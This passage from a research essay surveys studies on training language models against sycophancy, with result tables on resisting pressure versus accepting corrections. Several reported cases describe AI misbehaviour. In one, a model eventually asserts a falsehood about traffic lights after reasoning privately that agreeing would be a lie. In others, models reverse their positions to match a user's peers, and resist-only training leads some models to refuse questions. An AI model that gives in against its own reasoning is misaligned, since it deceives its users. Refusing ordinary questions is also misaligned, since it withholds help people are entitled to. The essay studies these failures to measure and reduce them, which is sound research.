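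3. The software pairs two replies to the same message that give different answers, and marks the one with more points as preferred.
4. Pairs that teach resistance are more common, so the team discards some of them to balance the two kinds.

In one of their examples, the right answer is Shirley Bassey and a speaker proposes Paul McCartney. The reply "I disagree, it's definitely Shirley Bassey" earns three points, one for its own answer and two for correct answers further down the conversation. If a reply accepting McCartney led to only one correct answer, it would earn one point, so training would favour the disagreement. When the first speaker is right, the same rule favours conceding. It can also favour a reply that contains no answer but leads to a good one later, which a filter on single messages would miss.

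The trained model first learned to reproduce the preferred replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raised their probability relative to that of the rejected replies. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B, which learned from the smaller models' conversations.

| Measure | Untrained | Accept-only | Resist-only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a right answer when challenged | 54.5% | 41.7% | 50.7% | 80.4% |
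| Adopts a right answer when corrected | 61.5% | 66.2% | 13.7% | 68.7% |
| Average of the two | 58.0% | 54.0% | 32.2% | 74.6% |
| Adopts misinformation (lower is better) | 60.8% | 85.8% | 15.1% | 22.7% |
| Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" | 73.1% → 40.1% | 65.2% → 55.7% | 43.9% → 43.5% | 73.2% → 73.4% |

Resist-only training looks best on the misinformation test, which never offers the model a good correction. It did very badly on the mixed test, partly because some of the resist-only models learned to refuse questions. Models with balanced training were better than the untrained model at both resisting misinformation and accepting good corrections. Balanced training also helped when the 70B model discussed questions with a weaker partner. Without it, the team's accuracy was as much as 8.7 points lower depending on which model spoke first. The training made the order matter much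 less, including on common-sense questions unlike the trivia in the training data.

To see whether the model had learned to recognise good arguments, the team looked at what predicted a change of answer in a balanced 8B model. Only the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative mattered, and together they predicted about 96% of the decisions. The model seems to have learned to adopt whichever answer it already found more plausible, which works well for trivia because plausible answers tend to be right. In the running example, a model with this habit would accept the objection from simplicity if its training text had made honesty seem likely to win out, and reject it otherwise, regardless of how good the reply about overseers' regular errors was.

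The scoring rule also needs reference answers. An expert rating of the reply could replace the point for a right answer, so that a justified partial concession would score higher than giving in completely or stubbornly refusing to concede. None of the comparisons tested this change or included essays containing the same arguments as the trees.

### When resistance becomes stubbornness

Later work confirms that one-sided training overcorrects. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested how models respond when they get a question wrong and a user tentatively suggests the right answer. After fine-tuning against sycophancy, three models accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. The paper's reinforcement learning method raised that to between 65% and 80%.

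Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested responses to pressure without evidence separately from responses to evidence. In one condition, the user proposed a wrong answer after the model had answered correctly. In the other, the model received a reference note after answering incorrectly. They used DPO to train copies of the model to resist the pressure, use the evidence, or do both. The figures are percentage-point changes for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four datasets.

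| Training data | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure | −31.8 | −15.6 |
| Using evidence | +2.6 | +5.5 |
| Both | −20.8 | +8.4 |

Training on both improved both on average for this model, although it became more likely to give in on arithmetic problems. The method worked less well with Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave in before joint training and gave in more often afterward on three of the four datasets. So a balanced training set can help, but it doesn't reliably produce a balanced model.

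The same trade-off appears among frontier models. Shapira and colleagues gave models an answer that contradicted their own, attributed either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% of the time against 78%), but it also adopted the trustworthy source's answer less often (27% against 98%). On half of the questions, changing the answer would have been an improvement. Prompts against sycophancy reduced both kinds of change.

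Their sources supplied authority but no argument. LMCA's raters give an appeal to authority a strength of zero, so a model could do well on this test and still be poor at weighing objections. Many philosophers would also say that Sonnet is right to defer to a textbook on a chemistry question but shouldn't do so on an open question about deception.

Not every change after an empty challenge is sycophancy. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and counted the errors they repaired as well as the right answers they dropped. When Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens to reply, it corrected 12% of its errors and its accuracy slipped by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. If a is the initial accuracy, c the share of errors corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, the challenge helps when

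a < c / (c + k).

For the longer replies, that threshold is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or 76%, and the model began at 66%. The challenge contained no evidence, but it gave the model a chance to check its work. On a contested claim the model has less to check against, and nobody knows a, c or k. Lee's models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Tests of thread-trained models should still let them finish reasoning before they answer.

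### Pressure over many turns

A short test can miss a model that gives in only over several turns. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) covers 17 models and reports that alignment training made them more sycophantic, while larger size and reasoning training helped them resist. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) describes sycophancy getting worse over successive turns.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 25 turns and newer models. Another language model played a user who was sure of something false and never conceded. Each turn, it had to make a new argument using one of 23 kinds of fallacy or plain pushback. The run ended when the tested model asserted the false claim in its own voice. The test used 100 questions with a false factual assumption and 100 that assumed a stereotype was true.

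| Model | False facts: turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotypes: turn 5 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The failure rates are cumulative, so they can't go down, and a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. For GPT-5.6 Terra on false facts, the risk fell as the conversation went on. Of the 75 runs that hadn't failed after five turns, 20 failed in the next five, but of the 55 that hadn't failed after ten turns, only 8 failed in the next five. The totals are bad even when models don't become more likely to fail over time. A few of the failures, up to 8% for these models, were on questions where the model didn't state the correct position to begin with.

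Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for fallacious logic and 22% for plain pushback. In many failures, the model's private reasoning still contained the correct position. DeepSeek, for example, eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight, after reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. Such a model needs a reason to state the answer it has already worked out, and more practice at evaluating arguments may not provide one.

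*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses opinion questions, which are closer to contested claims. In one example, a user reports that most people they know oppose making the Pledge of Allegiance mandatory in public schools. The model reasons that the majority is against it, so "my answer should reflect that", and reverses its answer. Fine-tuning against this behaviour sometimes made it worse. Before training, one model supported a ban on gutka, a chewing tobacco, through five turns of pushback, but after training it dropped that position at the first.

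Training on forum threads might help a little to keep models from giving in to persistence. Tan and colleagues found that people on ChangeMyView almost never changed their minds after a challenger had replied five times, so those threads would contain very few examples of people being worn down. They would also contain very few late concessions to a good argument, and a model trained on them could learn to ignore any argument made after the fifth reply.

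### Fine-tuning on both sides of a question

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model on both sides of contested questions and then measured its confidence in each side. Krestnikov trained models on contradictory solutions, but measured how likely they were to write each one. A model that is equally likely to write two opposite conclusions has learned how often people write them, and may still report 90% confidence in whichever one it writes.

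*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) provides some evidence about one-sided text by studying what happens when a model trains on harmless examples of persuasion. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score for attempting to persuade rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories and from 59% to 72% on harmless matters of opinion. Its score on controversial claims was already 78% and barely changed, but the trained model often took a definite side in the examples printed in the paper. A collection of confident essays could have a similar effect even if it were split evenly between opposing conclusions, because every essay would show a writer who is sure.

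An experiment could train one copy of a model on opposing essays and another on threads containing the same arguments, then put both through the exchange about later checks, with the user arguing each side in turn. The essay model might pick a side and defend it, or settle at 50% and stay there. The thread model would appear to reason better if, whichever side the user argued, it changed its confidence after the first objection, ignored the repetition, and kept its confidence in the narrower claim.
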